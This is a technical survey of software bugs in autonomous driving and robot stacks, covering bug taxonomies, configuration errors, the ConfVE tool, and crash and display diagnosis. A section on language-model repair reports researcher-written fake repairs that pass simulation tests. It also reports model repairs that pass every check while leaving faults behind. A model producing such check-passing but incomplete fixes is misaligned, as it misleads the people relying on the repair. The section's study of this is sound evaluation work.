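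Chen and colleagues classify 54% of the repair purposes they recorded in driving stacks as patterns common to all kinds of software. The other 46% are specific to driving, and half of those are improvements to path planning. ROBUST has no comparable group, but it also has no road vehicles, and several of its systems are software drivers or libraries that don't plan routes. Its robots may have fewer planning bugs because they have less planning software.

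The type of mistake is also less specific to self-driving software than the knowledge needed to recognize it. Any programmer can write a condition that is too broad, but recognizing that Apollo's condition was too broad required knowing which movements of a neighbouring car matter when overtaking.

### Repair by language models

Language models can write long changes directly, so the number of possible edits no longer limits them in the same way, but they still need a way to check whether a repair works. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software often has tests that are easy to run after every edit. For a robot, someone usually has to build a simulation or run the machine, then decide whether it behaved correctly. In ROBUST, developers added or changed a test for only 15 of the 156 bugs that appeared when the software started or ran.

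Tuzikov tested repairs by having a simulated robot drive with the repaired code. He collected 33 real defects in Nav2, a widely used navigation system for ROS 2. For each defect, three Anthropic models received a description of the failure and the complete files that needed changing. Each model had one attempt at a repair and could not run the code.

| Model | Repaired defects, out of 33 |
|---|---|
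| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 (24%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 (36%) |

These results cast doubt on the idea that short repairs are easy to automate. The correct repairs had a median length of 15 lines and never exceeded 55. The type of failure mattered more than the length of the repair. At least one model repaired each of the six defects that Tuzikov judged mainly by whether the software kept running, but only 8 of the 27 that he judged by how the robot behaved. No model repaired any of the four defects in core algorithms or in the part that decides the order of the robot's actions. Four defects are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result fits the expectation that wrong algorithms are the hardest to repair.

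The true success rates could be higher or lower. Tuzikov wrote fake repairs for 11 of the defects, and all of them passed the simulation tests. In the AMCL example, the fake repair accepts a new value for the divisor, reports success and stores the number where no other code reads it. This prevents the division by zero, but the user can no longer change the setting. The simulation doesn't reveal the problem because the robot drives much as it would after a proper repair. A stricter statistical comparison of the same drives rejected 4 of the 11 fakes and none of five correct repairs.

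The test could also reject good repairs. Each repair had to succeed in three simulated drives, and small differences in timing can change the outcome of a drive. A correct repair that succeeds in 90% of drives would pass all three only 73% of the time.

Dan obtained much better results with newer models on 97 real bugs from Nav2, ArduPilot (autopilot software) and tf2 (the ROS library for coordinate systems). Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 91% of them, GPT 6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each repaired 88%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 repaired 76%.

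The difference between the two experiments' results reflects their methods as well as the progress of the models. Dan let the models search the code, run tests and read the original bug report. He judged the repairs with the developers' own tests, which the models could not see, instead of with simulated drives. The original fixes were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Tuzikov found no sign that this helped the models in his experiment, where they did as well on defects with newer public fixes as on those with older ones.

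The best models had nearly perfect scores on Dan's artificial faults. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a repair that passed every check in 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. GPT 6.1 removed both in 25 of its 49 repairs that passed.

Claude Opus 5.5 did not necessarily overlook all 32 faults that it left behind. Eighteen were numbers whose correct value did not appear in the instructions, and Dan had asked for minimal repairs. When the instructions described the correct form of every fault that was harmless on its own, the model removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs.

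Neither experiment included bugs from Apollo or Autoware, so it is unclear how well current models would repair bugs that cause a faulty lane change or a badly timed stop. Chen and colleagues offer their 1,331 fixes for such tests. They recommend specialized tools for common edits, such as corrections to return values and misused functions. Since the models in Tuzikov's experiment failed on many short repairs, tools built around common edits may help less than tools that can check how the car drives after a repair.

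In both experiments, the models also received a description of the problem they had to repair. *SWE-sweep* (2026) instead tested seven language models on software projects that contained many real bugs, with no information about what the bugs were or where to look. The collection included 4,068 bugs from 100 projects, among them the computer-vision library OpenCV. The best model fixed 4.7% of the bugs, and finding them was generally harder than repairing them.

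## Configuration, build and dependency failures

Besides its own driving code, a self-driving stack relies on outside libraries, scripts that turn source code into working programs, and the configuration files those programs read. Mistakes in configuration caused 136 of the 499 bugs that Garcia and colleagues collected, almost as many as wrong algorithms did. Of these configuration bugs, 102 were in Autoware and 34 were in Apollo.

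### How these failures arise

Before a stack can run, a compiler has to translate its source code and connect it to the libraries it uses. Suppose a new version of ROS renames a function that 40 Autoware files call. Autoware's code will no longer compile, even though its developers have changed nothing. They can postpone the problem by staying with the old version. Docker helps by packaging a program with its libraries, so that everyone who uses the same package gets the same versions. However, the files that describe the package can also contain mistakes. Garcia and colleagues counted 13 bugs in the Docker components of the two projects, seven of which prevented the software from building or installing.

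A program that compiles can still fail when it starts. For example, someone may move a neural network to a new folder and forget to update the path in the detector's settings. The detector then finds nothing in the old folder and shuts down. If an outdated copy is still there, the detector starts normally with the wrong network, which is harder to notice. In Autoware, a bug prevented the runtime manager, which starts and stops modules, from saving its parameters.

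Finally, the stack may start and run but drive badly because a configuration option has a poorly chosen value. *Misconfiguration Software Testing for Failure Emergence in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Apollo's planner. The option accel_penalty, which defaults to 1.0, controls how strongly the planner avoids acceleration. With a value of 8,988.8, the car changed lanes so slowly that it spent too long on the line between them.

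### What the 2020 bugs looked like

| Symptom of the configuration bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Software does not build or install | 79 |
| Crash | 13 |
| Display error | 10 |
| Module or system does not start | 8 |
| Driving symptom | 5 |
| Logic error | 5 |
| Explicit safety or security problem | 3 |
| Camera error | 2 |
| Error reading or writing data | 1 |
| Other or unreported | 10 |

Configuration mistakes caused 79 of the 81 build errors in the whole sample. Three of the five driving symptoms concerned speed, one concerned stopping and one concerned the trajectory.

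Bad settings probably affect driving more often than these five bugs indicate, because Garcia and colleagues defined the category as changes to files for compilation, building, compatibility and installation. A badly tuned number in the planner could fall under wrong calculations or wrong assignments instead.

Garcia and colleagues attribute Autoware's build errors largely to changes in outside software, such as new ROS releases that required major changes to Autoware. Apollo was less exposed to such changes after it switched to Cyber RT.

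They also suggest that the build systems might matter. Autoware used the ROS build system, which is based on CMake, an older tool, while Apollo used Bazel, a newer tool from Google. They don't explain how the choice of build system would cause more errors. It is possibly because CMake projects often use whatever libraries they find on the developer's computer, so the same code may compile on one machine and fail on another. Bazel makes it easier to specify exact library versions for all developers.

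There is little evidence for either explanation, because the study did not separate the effect of the build system from other differences between the projects. Autoware's records also begin in August 2015, almost two years before Apollo's, so its developers had more time to encounter new ROS releases. Some of Autoware's 102 entries may also be duplicates.

### Configuration fixes in the 2025 study

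In their 2025 study of bug-fix patterns, Chen and colleagues sorted these repairs into three groups. The percentages are shares of all the repair purposes they recorded.

| Purpose of the repair | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Build and compilation | 8.5% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Dependency update | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Total | 20.9% | 15.8% | 17.1% |

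Apollo has the larger total here, but Autoware had three times as many configuration bugs in 2020. As with module integration, Autoware's many path-planning repairs distort the comparison. Without them, the three groups make up 23% of the purposes in Apollo and 22% in Autoware.

Adapting Autoware to a new ROS release can require editing the build files of many packages, so the study's single-file rule probably excluded many of the repairs Garcia and colleagues had in mind.

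The most common repair of this kind was a change to the system's settings, which developers made 177 times. They also changed a file's imports 49 times, updated dependencies 42 times and corrected the path to a parameter 39 times.

Perception had 35 configuration and environment fixes, roughly a fifth of the total, probably because it depends on more things outside its own code than other modules do. Each camera, lidar and radar has its own settings, and each neural network needs a model file and usually libraries for the graphics processor. Chen and colleagues say that perception is particularly sensitive to configuration, but that does little to explain the number.

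The 2020 data fit this explanation. Build errors made up 19 of the 83 perception bugs (23%), but 4 of the 135 planning bugs (3%). Planning consists mostly of the projects' own code, so changes in outside libraries should affect it less.

### Testing alternative settings with ConfVE

Bug reports include only the bad settings that somebody noticed. ConfVE, a tool Chen and colleagues presented in 2024, searches for others by changing a stack's settings and checking in simulation whether the car drives worse. Five of its developers also worked on the 2025 bug-fix study.

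Apollo has 1,943 options that users can change without recompiling the software, and Autoware has 2,475. One study tested 277 options in the planning module of Apollo 7.0 and 245 in the part of Autoware 1.0 that adjusts speed to traffic rules and road features. Even if each of the 277 Apollo options had only two possible values, they would have more than 10^83 combinations. Simulations also run in real time, so a 30-second drive takes 30 seconds to test.

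ConfVE therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and varies them. It works as follows:

1. Existing tools supply driving scenarios, each with a route, other road users and sometimes traffic lights. ConfVE selects ten, favouring those with rare violations, many different planning decisions and winding routes.
2. ConfVE runs each scenario ten times with the default settings and records every violation.
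3. It creates 20 alternative configurations by changing option values and mixing configurations. Each mutation changes only one option, which makes it easier to see which change caused a problem.
4. It replays the scenarios with each configuration, for up to 30 seconds in Apollo and 60 seconds in Autoware. Apollo's planner receives the obstacles' positions directly, without going through perception.
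5. Nine oracles check the result. Six concern driving, such as braking or accelerating at more than 4 metres per second squared. The other three detect modules that fail to start, respond too slowly or produce the wrong output.
6. ConfVE discards violations that resemble those from the default runs, then groups similar ones together to remove duplicates.
7. The configurations with the most numerous and varied new violations, the most planning decisions and the most winding routes become the basis for the next round.

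Some configuration values stop the planner from starting. This hides other problems, such as speeding and hard braking, because the car never moves. When a value causes such a failure, ConfVE narrows the range it searches. For example, if an option has a default of 10 and the planner fails at 5,000, ConfVE stops trying values above 5,000.

The experiments consisted of 124,950 simulated tests over 990 hours, including tests of two competing methods. ConfVE found 7,045 new violations, or 1,818 after removing duplicates. These are averages over three runs of each experiment.

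| New violation | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long on a lane boundary | 338 | 77 | 415 |
| Hard braking | 259 | 121 | 380 |
| Module does not start | 313 | 62 | 375 |
| Speeding | 223 | 0 | 223 |
| Module runs but gives wrong output | 174 | 8 | 182 |
| Module responds too slowly | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Lane change in a junction | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Fast acceleration | 28 | 11 | 39 |
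| Collision | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Total | 1,492 | 326 | 1,818 |

About 64% of the violations concern driving. Collisions are rare partly because ConfVE does not count those where another road user hits the car from the side or from behind, and partly because the car never meets an obstacle in some scenarios.

In the same time, pairwise testing, which tries combinations of values for every pair of options, found 1,427 distinct violations. ConfVD, an older tool that chooses wrong values according to the type of option, found 1,096. ConfVE's advantage was much smaller on Autoware, where it found 326 violations, compared with 292 for pairwise testing and 304 for ConfVD.

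The 1,818 violations are not all separate bugs. ConfVE distinguishes violations partly by the car's position, speed and direction, so one bad setting can produce several violations if it causes trouble in different places. Some violations may not come from the settings, because the same scenario can turn out differently each time. If a violation occurs in 5% of drives with the default settings, there is a 60% chance that it will not occur in any of ten drives, and ConfVE could then wrongly attribute it to a new configuration.

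It is also unclear how many of these settings anyone would use. An engineer is unlikely to raise a penalty from 1 to almost 9,000 on purpose, though a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit could produce a very large error. The totals count such extreme values together with plausible ones.

ConfVE's results are more convincing as evidence that the stacks do too little to reject bad values. The researchers found limits in the code for only 15 of the 197 numeric options in Apollo's planning file, and some of those limits were very loose, such as one that only required a nonzero value. The permitted ranges are also largely undocumented, so an engineer who adapts Apollo to a heavier vehicle has little guidance on how far to change a value.

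The Autoware Foundation's *Advancing Software Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls misconfiguration a known risk in real deployments, though it doesn't describe any incidents. It also reports that ConfVE's lead developer wrote a tool that standardizes the configuration of Autoware's programs. Standardized configuration files should make mistakes easier to spot, but they can't show whether a value is safe.

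### Finding the parameter behind a collision

ConfVE changes working settings to find failures, while parameter-based debugging starts with a failure and looks for setting changes that prevent it. The debugging approach was developed on a path planner from an industrial partner, not on Apollo or Autoware.

Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, explain that the planner lists possible paths, calculates a cost for each and picks the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum of several concerns, such as safety. Suppose the car approaches a parked van and has two options:

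| Path | Danger | Discomfort | Cost with danger weight 1 | Cost with danger weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the van | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Swerve around it | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Raising the danger weight from 1 to 2 makes the planner swerve instead of passing close to the van, with no change to the code.

The researchers used this property to decide which simulated collisions count as failures. Some collisions are unavoidable, for instance when another car pulls out at the last moment. They call a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights does not crash. A genetic algorithm searches for scenarios and alternative weights together. It optimizes for a much safer drive than the original and the smallest possible change to the weights. A small change is more useful to an engineer because it shows which weights matter.

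New weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others, so the team extended the search to find weights that prevent several collisions at once.

*Parameter-Based Testing and Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Arcaini, Calo and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to debugging. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026), the method varies the parameters of the planner's cost function to find which ones cause a failure. It then treats the repair as an optimization problem, searching for values that correct the behaviour without causing new faults.

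Testing new weights can locate a bad parameter without anyone reading the code, but the new weights can also hide a bug elsewhere, such as one that makes the planner overestimate its distance from obstacles. The result also depends on the tests. If none of them includes a cyclist, the new weights may make the system handle cyclists worse.

*A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) addresses part of this problem by changing the planner's weights to judge whether a set of tests is sufficient. If a weight can change without affecting any test, the tests provide little evidence about whether its value is right.

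There may also be no single set of weights that suits every situation. Calò and colleagues concluded that their planner had no best configuration. *Leveraging Test Logs for Building a Self-Adaptive Path Planner* describes a version, built by members of the group, that adjusts its weights while driving, using a store of earlier simulated collisions and the weights that avoided them. This makes the planner more flexible but its failures harder to diagnose, because a developer needs to know which weights were active at the time.

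### Whether build errors matter for safety

The simplest argument for excluding build errors from a discussion of safety is that software that does not compile cannot drive a car. These errors are also obvious and usually appear on a developer's computer, before anyone is on the road. Including them makes dangerous bugs look rarer than they are. Excluding build and documentation errors raises the share of driving symptoms in the 2020 study to 38%.

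Garcia and colleagues argue that build errors matter indirectly, because they take up time that engineers could spend making the car drive safely. This is plausible, but they counted bugs, not the hours spent fixing them. Correcting a version number may take five minutes, while understanding a faulty lane change may take weeks.

Build problems can also keep users on old software. A company that cannot compile the latest release for its vehicles misses that release's driving fixes and may keep using third-party libraries with known security holes. Build scripts can cause more direct harm if they leave out a component when a library is missing. The rest of the stack still compiles, and the car may run without one of its detectors unless another check detects the omission.

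Three of the five bugs that Garcia and colleagues labelled as explicit safety or security problems came from configuration mistakes. That label also covers privacy breaches and other security problems, so these bugs did not necessarily make the car drive dangerously.

On balance, ordinary build errors should be studied as maintenance costs rather than driving hazards. But some configuration errors can be hazards, because a wrong path or parameter can compile without error and take effect only when the car is moving.

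## Visible symptoms and what they say about the cause

A developer investigating a failure usually starts with a symptom, such as a car that brakes for no reason or a program that has stopped running. Garcia and colleagues gave each of their 499 entries one of 20 symptoms. They note that a bug fitting two categories may count twice.

| Symptom | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Driving symptoms* | *100* | *40* | *140* |
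| Speed | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Trajectory | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Lane position | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Stopping | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Turning | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Localization | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Traffic lights | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle handling | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *General software symptoms* | *83* | *150* | *233* |
| Build error | 15 | 66 | 81 |
| Logic error | 33 | 24 | 57 |
| Crash | 24 | 29 | 53 |
| Faulty display | 10 | 29 | 39 |
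| Hang | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *The rest* | *60* | *66* | *126* |
| Documentation error | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| Unreported | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Module or system does not start | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Error reading or writing data | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Camera error | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Explicit safety or security problem | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Driving symptoms make up 41% of the entries for Apollo but only 16% of those for Autoware. The researchers could not identify the symptom of 25 Autoware bugs, but even if all 25 affected driving, Autoware's share would rise only to 25%.

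### Driving symptoms

Speed problems are the most common driving symptom. Many decisions in a planner depend on the car's speed, so there are many places to make a mistake. For example, one driving bug in Apollo's planner involved a condition that compares the car's speed with the limit for a U-turn.

Trajectory symptoms, unlike the others, can describe an output inside the software stack instead of a movement of the car. In the overtaking bug described earlier, a wrong prediction left the car waiting behind an almost stationary vehicle. Zheng and colleagues call the visible symptom an incomplete task, which is not among the 20 categories. A researcher could file this bug under trajectory, because the predicted path was wrong, or under lane position, because the car failed to pull out. The category totals therefore depend partly on whether researchers label the wrong output or the car's resulting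 behaviour.

A single drive can also show several symptoms. In the unresolved report *The vehicle drives backward at the starting point*, a user running Autoware in a simulator describes a planned trajectory that first led backward, although the destination was not behind the car. The trajectory then looked stable, but the car could not move.

*longitudinal_controller makes an emergency stop before reaching the destination* describes another simulated car, which stopped just after a corner because Autoware perceived an obstacle in its path. The car never set off again, even though the road ahead was clear afterwards. The report is filed under the control module, although the first sign of trouble was a perceived obstacle.

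When a car stays stopped after the reason for stopping has gone, one possible cause is a mistake in state management, the code that keeps track of what the car is doing. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues recorded 178 repair patterns for stopping and parking symptoms. Of these, 23 (13%) concerned state management, compared with 5.4% of all the repair purposes they recorded. State management is therefore worth checking early, although most repairs for these symptoms concerned something else.

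A stationary car can have very different causes. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which presents a method for turning written reports into simulated driving scenarios, describes three cases in Autoware:

- The car started in the opposite lane, facing the right way. One planner produced several straight paths, and their identifiers did not match those in a second planner. The software entered an infinite loop and eventually crashed.
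- With several other vehicles nearby, the car sometimes failed to set off even though it had a valid path. The researchers blame poor coordination between planning and control.
- On wet, slippery roads, the software kept issuing control commands, but the car sometimes stayed where it was.

Different causes can look the same to someone watching from the pavement, so a developer has to inspect the messages inside the stack to tell them apart. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) notes that the ROBUST study of robot bugs found a similar pattern, in which failures often involve several communicating components even when the repair is in one file.

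### General software symptoms

Build errors, discussed in the previous section, are the largest group. Logic errors are the second largest, and include any wrong behaviour that does not stop the program and fits no other category. Developers often report these bugs before anything has visibly gone wrong, because the code could cause trouble later. For instance, a developer may notice that a function returns centimetres where its future callers will expect metres.

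A crash ends a program or module improperly. In *[Autoware 1.12.0] astar avoid crashes*, a user reports that a program for steering around obstacles crashed near the destination when it received a new route shorter than the current one. Another user turned on an option meant to display collision checks at stop lines, and Autoware's planning module crashed and stayed down until a restart.

In a hang, the program is still running but no longer responds. All three hangs in the 2020 study came from concurrency mistakes. For example, two parts of a program can each wait for the other to release a resource, so neither can continue.

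A module's failure to start is a separate category from a crash. Eight of the 12 failures to start came from configuration, which is plausible because many programs read their settings at startup.

### Why only five bugs have a safety label

Garcia and colleagues used the safety and security label only where a report named such a problem, but developers tend to describe what is wrong with the code and may not mention what could happen on a road. For example, the Autoware report about unstable steering at the end of a route describes its subject as a "correction of angular velocity plan" rather than in terms a passenger might use.

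A dangerous bug can also fit a more specific category than safety and security. For example, a bug that makes a car drive too fast through a bend would naturally be labelled as a speed problem. The proportion of dangerous bugs among the 140 with driving symptoms is unknown, but if it were just one in ten, there would be 14 of them, almost three times as many as in the safety and security category.

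Only one of the five labelled bugs was in planning, and none were in perception, localization or control. The other four were in shared tools, the Docker files and the communication with the vehicle's electronics. The category therefore gives little indication of how many bugs could cause an accident.

The figures are similarly low in the 2025 study, where safety improvements account for 0.5% of the repair purposes that Chen and colleagues recorded, and security improvements for 0.2%. These figures are also a poor measure of danger, because a repair that stops a car from cutting in front of a lorry could be counted as better path planning rather than safety.

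### From a symptom back to its cause

Garcia and colleagues' table lists the symptoms that each kind of mistake produced, but a developer with a faulty car needs to work from the symptom back to the cause. In the table below, "short repairs" combines the four causes that usually took 20 lines or fewer to fix: wrong assignments, wrong conditions, wrong calculations and missing checks.

| Symptom | Wrong algorithm | Short repairs | Configuration | Memory | Other causes | Total |
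|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build error | 0 | 1 | 79 | 0 | 1 | 81 |
| Logic error | 23 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
| Crash | 12 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 53 |
| Speed | 15 | 22 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Faulty display | 15 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| Trajectory | 19 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Lane position | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Stopping | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| All 499 bugs | 139 | 126 | 136 | 15 | 83 | 499 |

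Some symptoms narrow the search much more than others. Build errors almost always came from configuration, while crashes could have almost any cause. Configuration caused the most crashes, with 13, while wrong algorithms caused 12 and memory errors caused 10. The four causes with short repairs together accounted for 15.

When the symptom is a speed problem, it makes sense to look for a small mistake first. The four causes with short repairs produced 22 of the 42 speed bugs, including eight from wrong conditions, while wrong algorithms produced 15. Trajectory and lane position bugs came more often from wrong algorithms (36) than from those four causes (17). One possible reason is that speed often depends on individual limits and thresholds, whereas the shape of a path comes from a longer calculation.

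Memory errors show why it matters which way one reads the table:

| | Crash | Other symptom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Other cause | 43 | 441 | 484 |
| Total | 53 | 446 | 499 |

Of the 15 memory bugs, 10 (67%) caused a crash, but those 10 made up only 19% of the 53 crashes. If a developer started every crash investigation by looking for a memory error, the cause would be something else in about four out of five cases.

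Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same result:

P(memory error | crash) = P(crash | memory error) × P(memory error) / P(crash) = 0.667 × 0.030 / 0.106 ≈ 0.19

A crash raises the probability that a bug was caused by a memory error from 3% to 19%. That probability is still low because memory errors are rare, but the crash is a useful clue. By contrast, configuration mistakes cause 27% of all bugs and 25% of crashes, so a crash barely changes their probability.

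The error message can narrow the search further, but it can also mislead. The program that crashed near its destination gave the error std::bad_alloc, which means that it failed to allocate memory. The crash occurred when the new route was shorter than the old one, so the mistake may have been in how the program compared their lengths. Suppose it subtracts 120 route points from 100 and stores the result in a format that has no negative numbers. The −20 becomes a huge positive number, and the program tries to allocate far more memory than the computer has. The root cause would then be a wrong calculation or a missing check rather than a memory error.

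The percentages are only a rough guide to the cause of a new failure. They come from bugs that developers had fixed by mid-2019, and the table combines both projects. Three quarters of the configuration bugs were in Autoware, so configuration may be a more likely cause of a crash there than in Apollo. The timing of the failure also matters, because a program that crashes immediately is more likely to have a wrong file path in its settings than one that crashes after an hour of normal driving.

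### Faulty displays

Of the 39 display bugs, 15 came from wrong algorithms, 10 from configuration and 9 from the four causes with short repairs. Sixteen were in utilities, the shared tools that support other components, and the other 23 were spread across the stack, including perception, planning and the sensor drivers. The utilities count is partly a result of classification, because the researchers' list of affected components has no separate entry for the operator display.

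When the picture on the screen is wrong, the cause is either a fault in the display software or wrong data sent to it. A display fault can be harmless to the car. For example, Autoware's release notes for a November 2026 update of its display plugins mention fixes for shading and duplicate road borders.

The second kind can be a sign of trouble elsewhere. In *Questions with NDT Localization and Vehicle Status*, shpark98 describes a robot that stood still while the screen showed it moving. A simulator was still running and publishing the robot's speed on the same channel as the program that used the robot's own measurements. Another user suspected that a false speed was the main problem. Autoware's localization uses the speed to update the robot's position when it cannot match the lidar scan to the map, so a false speed of 1 metre per second would put the estimated position 10 metres off after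 10 seconds.

To find out which kind of fault it is, a developer can compare the real value, the message and the screen. Suppose the car is parked:

| Real speed | Speed in the message | Speed on the screen | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | The display |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | The program that sends the message |
| 0 | Switches between 0 and 12 | Flickers | A second program on the same channel |

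To compare a value on the display with the message behind it, a developer needs to know which message the display uses. Autoware lists these messages for its on-screen overlay, which takes the speed from the vehicle's status and the traffic-light state from perception. According to Autoware's debugging guide, the developer can then print the message with ROS 2's command-line tools, plot it over time with rqt_plot, or use rqt_graph to see which programs are connected. Apollo's Dreamview display shows the output of the driving modules, according to the *Dreamview Usage Table*. Apollo also describes a tool called cyber_monitor, which shows live channel data in a terminal. Different units can cause a false alarm, because a speed of 10 metres per second in the message appears as 36 on a screen that uses kilometres per hour.

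Correct data can also look wrong if it arrives late. shlokgoel (2021), in *Bounding Box Error in 3D Perception Stack of Autoware.Auto*, asked why the boxes around detected objects kept rotating and did not line up with the lidar points. A developer replied that the boxes rotated because the detection method estimated an object's orientation from whichever points it had at that moment. The developer said the misalignment was probably due to delays in processing the lidar data and in converting coordinates.

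The developer suggested switching RViz, the ROS display program, to coordinates that move with the car, which would offset the second delay. Any remaining gap would then point to slow processing. Boxes that are 0.1 seconds late will be a metre out of place if the car is approaching an object at 10 metres per second. If the distance doesn't change, there should be no gap. This fits what shlokgoel saw in a separate test with a single vehicle at a fixed distance, where the boxes did seem to line up.

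In *Issue in /detected_polygons topic type visualizationmsgs/MarkerArray*, a user of the older Autoware describes a car that hit an obstacle instead of avoiding it. RViz also reported empty text and lines with too few points. The user printed the messages and found that the object tracker was sending empty fields, although the detector that fed it was working, so the RViz errors reflected a real fault. Only RViz read those messages, so they could not have caused the collision, but the same tracker may also have sent bad data to the planner. The discussion ended without a diagnosis.

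Developers rely on displays to find other bugs, so they may look in the wrong module if a display is misleading. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues counted 30 improvements to debugging tools among the repairs for display symptoms. They see this as evidence that developers value good visualizations and need better ones. They also counted 58 changes to the properties of graphical interfaces and 42 to how simulations appear on screen.

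A faulty display can be dangerous. If the screen leaves out a motorcycle in the next lane, an operator who has to approve lane changes may approve an unsafe one.

### Crashes and silent errors

Chen and colleagues' ranking of crashes above display faults is reasonable as a general rule, but it doesn't address the harder question of whether it is worse for a module to crash or to keep running and send wrong data.

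The 2020 study has 197 entries for driving symptoms and logic errors combined, compared with 56 for crashes and hangs. These counts do not show which group is more dangerous, and the crash reports rarely describe what would happen to the car.

A software crash can be serious. In one simulated drive, part of Autoware's planner crashed during a right turn. The trajectory stopped updating, and the car eventually stopped short of its destination. On a real road, it could have stopped across a lane of oncoming traffic. Garcia and colleagues also warn that a skilled attacker might be able to exploit a crash in the perception software.

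Software can detect a crash fairly easily because the messages stop. Autoware's *topic state monitor* describes a program that reports an error if a message never arrives, arrives much too rarely or stops arriving. The monitor can also catch a hang, which a check that the monitored program is still running would miss. Autoware's *Diagnostics* explains how such errors spread through a graph of dependencies. In its example, a camera error makes both perception and the autonomous driving mode report an error, while the emergency mode remains available.

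The car can then switch to a minimal risk manoeuvre. Autoware's *Fail-safe* lists three default manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, an emergency stop and pulling over to the side of the road. According to TIER IV's *mrm handler*, the car makes an emergency stop if the message listing the available driving modes is missing for more than 0.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 7 metres in that time.

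The topic monitor checks only timing, so a wrong message that arrives on time does not trigger it. If localization sends a position 40 centimetres too far to the left ten times a second, the monitor reports no error. Other checks may help. Autoware's trajectory validator, for example, could reject a path with an impossible bend, but a smooth path in slightly the wrong place may look normal. The robot with the false speed produced a warning that its lidar scan matched the map poorly, but its estimated position kept moving.

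The fallback has weaknesses too. Some of Autoware's minimal risk manoeuvres are special modes of ordinary modules, so if one of those modules crashes, the car could lose the manoeuvre it needs. An emergency stop can also cause a rear-end collision. These safeguards are described in Autoware's current documentation, which doesn't show how the 2019 version would have handled its software crashes.

Some developers have tried to limit the damage by restarting failed programs. One proposed change to Autoware would restart a program half a second after it died, because some programs were dying at random for unknown reasons. This could keep a car moving, but it would not fix the root cause.

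A silent error in a driving module is probably more dangerous than a crash that the stack detects and handles. But a crash may be worse if it goes undetected or if the fallback depends on the module that failed. A crash in a program that only draws the map is usually less serious than either kind of failure in a driving module.

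## Bugs in perception and localization

In their 2020 study, Garcia and colleagues found 83 bugs in perception and 57 in localization, which together make up 28% of the sample.

| Part of the module | Apollo | Autoware | Total | Crashes | Driving symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perception* | *30* | *53* | *83* | *20* | *12* |
| Object detection | 17 | 38 | 55 | 12 | 8 |
| Fusion of detections | 11 | 6 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
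| Object tracking | 2 | 9 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| *Localization* | *10* | *47* | *57* | *11* | *13* |
| Fusion of position estimates | 9 | 21 | 30 | 3 | 7 |
| Lidar matching | 1 | 26 | 27 | 8 | 6 |

Perception and localization have a smaller share of the 2025 sample. Of the fixes that Chen and colleagues linked to groups of algorithms, 39 belonged to perception and sensing, 8 to localization and 286 to planning and navigation. Autoware's many path-planning fixes dominate that sample, so the smaller share does not show that perception became more reliable.

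### Code around the neural network

A lidar detector consists of a neural network and a lot of conventional code. Before the network runs, that code selects the useful points, converts their coordinates, arranges the points in a grid and copies the grid to the GPU. Afterwards, it turns the network's output into boxes, removes duplicates and publishes the remaining boxes.

A mistake in any of these steps can cause a well-trained network to produce bad results. For example, a network might be trained on lidar intensities between 0 and 1, but a new lidar driver supplies values between 0 and 255. The software doesn't crash, but the network receives values unlike those it was trained on.

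Wrong coordinates can make every detection useless. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) describes a contest entry that scored zero for every class of object, although the file had the right format. The detector gave positions relative to the lidar, while the organizers' reference data used world coordinates, so no predicted box overlapped a real one. Converting the coordinates raised the average precision from 0 to 0.19 with no change to the detector. The organizers later corrected their data. An offset of half a metre would be harder to notice than a score of zero, because it would lower the score less and could be mistaken for the effect of poor training.

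Detectors also depend on accurate times and positions, so a localization bug can show up as a wrong detection. A single scan contains few points from a distant object, so Autoware's detector by default combines each scan with the previous one in map coordinates, according to the Autoware Foundation's *lidar centerpoint*. This requires the car's position at the time of each scan. At 15 metres per second and 10 scans per second, the car moves 1.5 metres between scans. If the code used the same position for both, a parked van would appear twice, 1.5 metres apart.

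A program may also crash if it uses up the graphics processor's own limited memory. Developers prepare neural networks for particular processors, so a version that works on one computer may fail to start on another. Autoware supports only one version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors.

### Tracking and fusing objects

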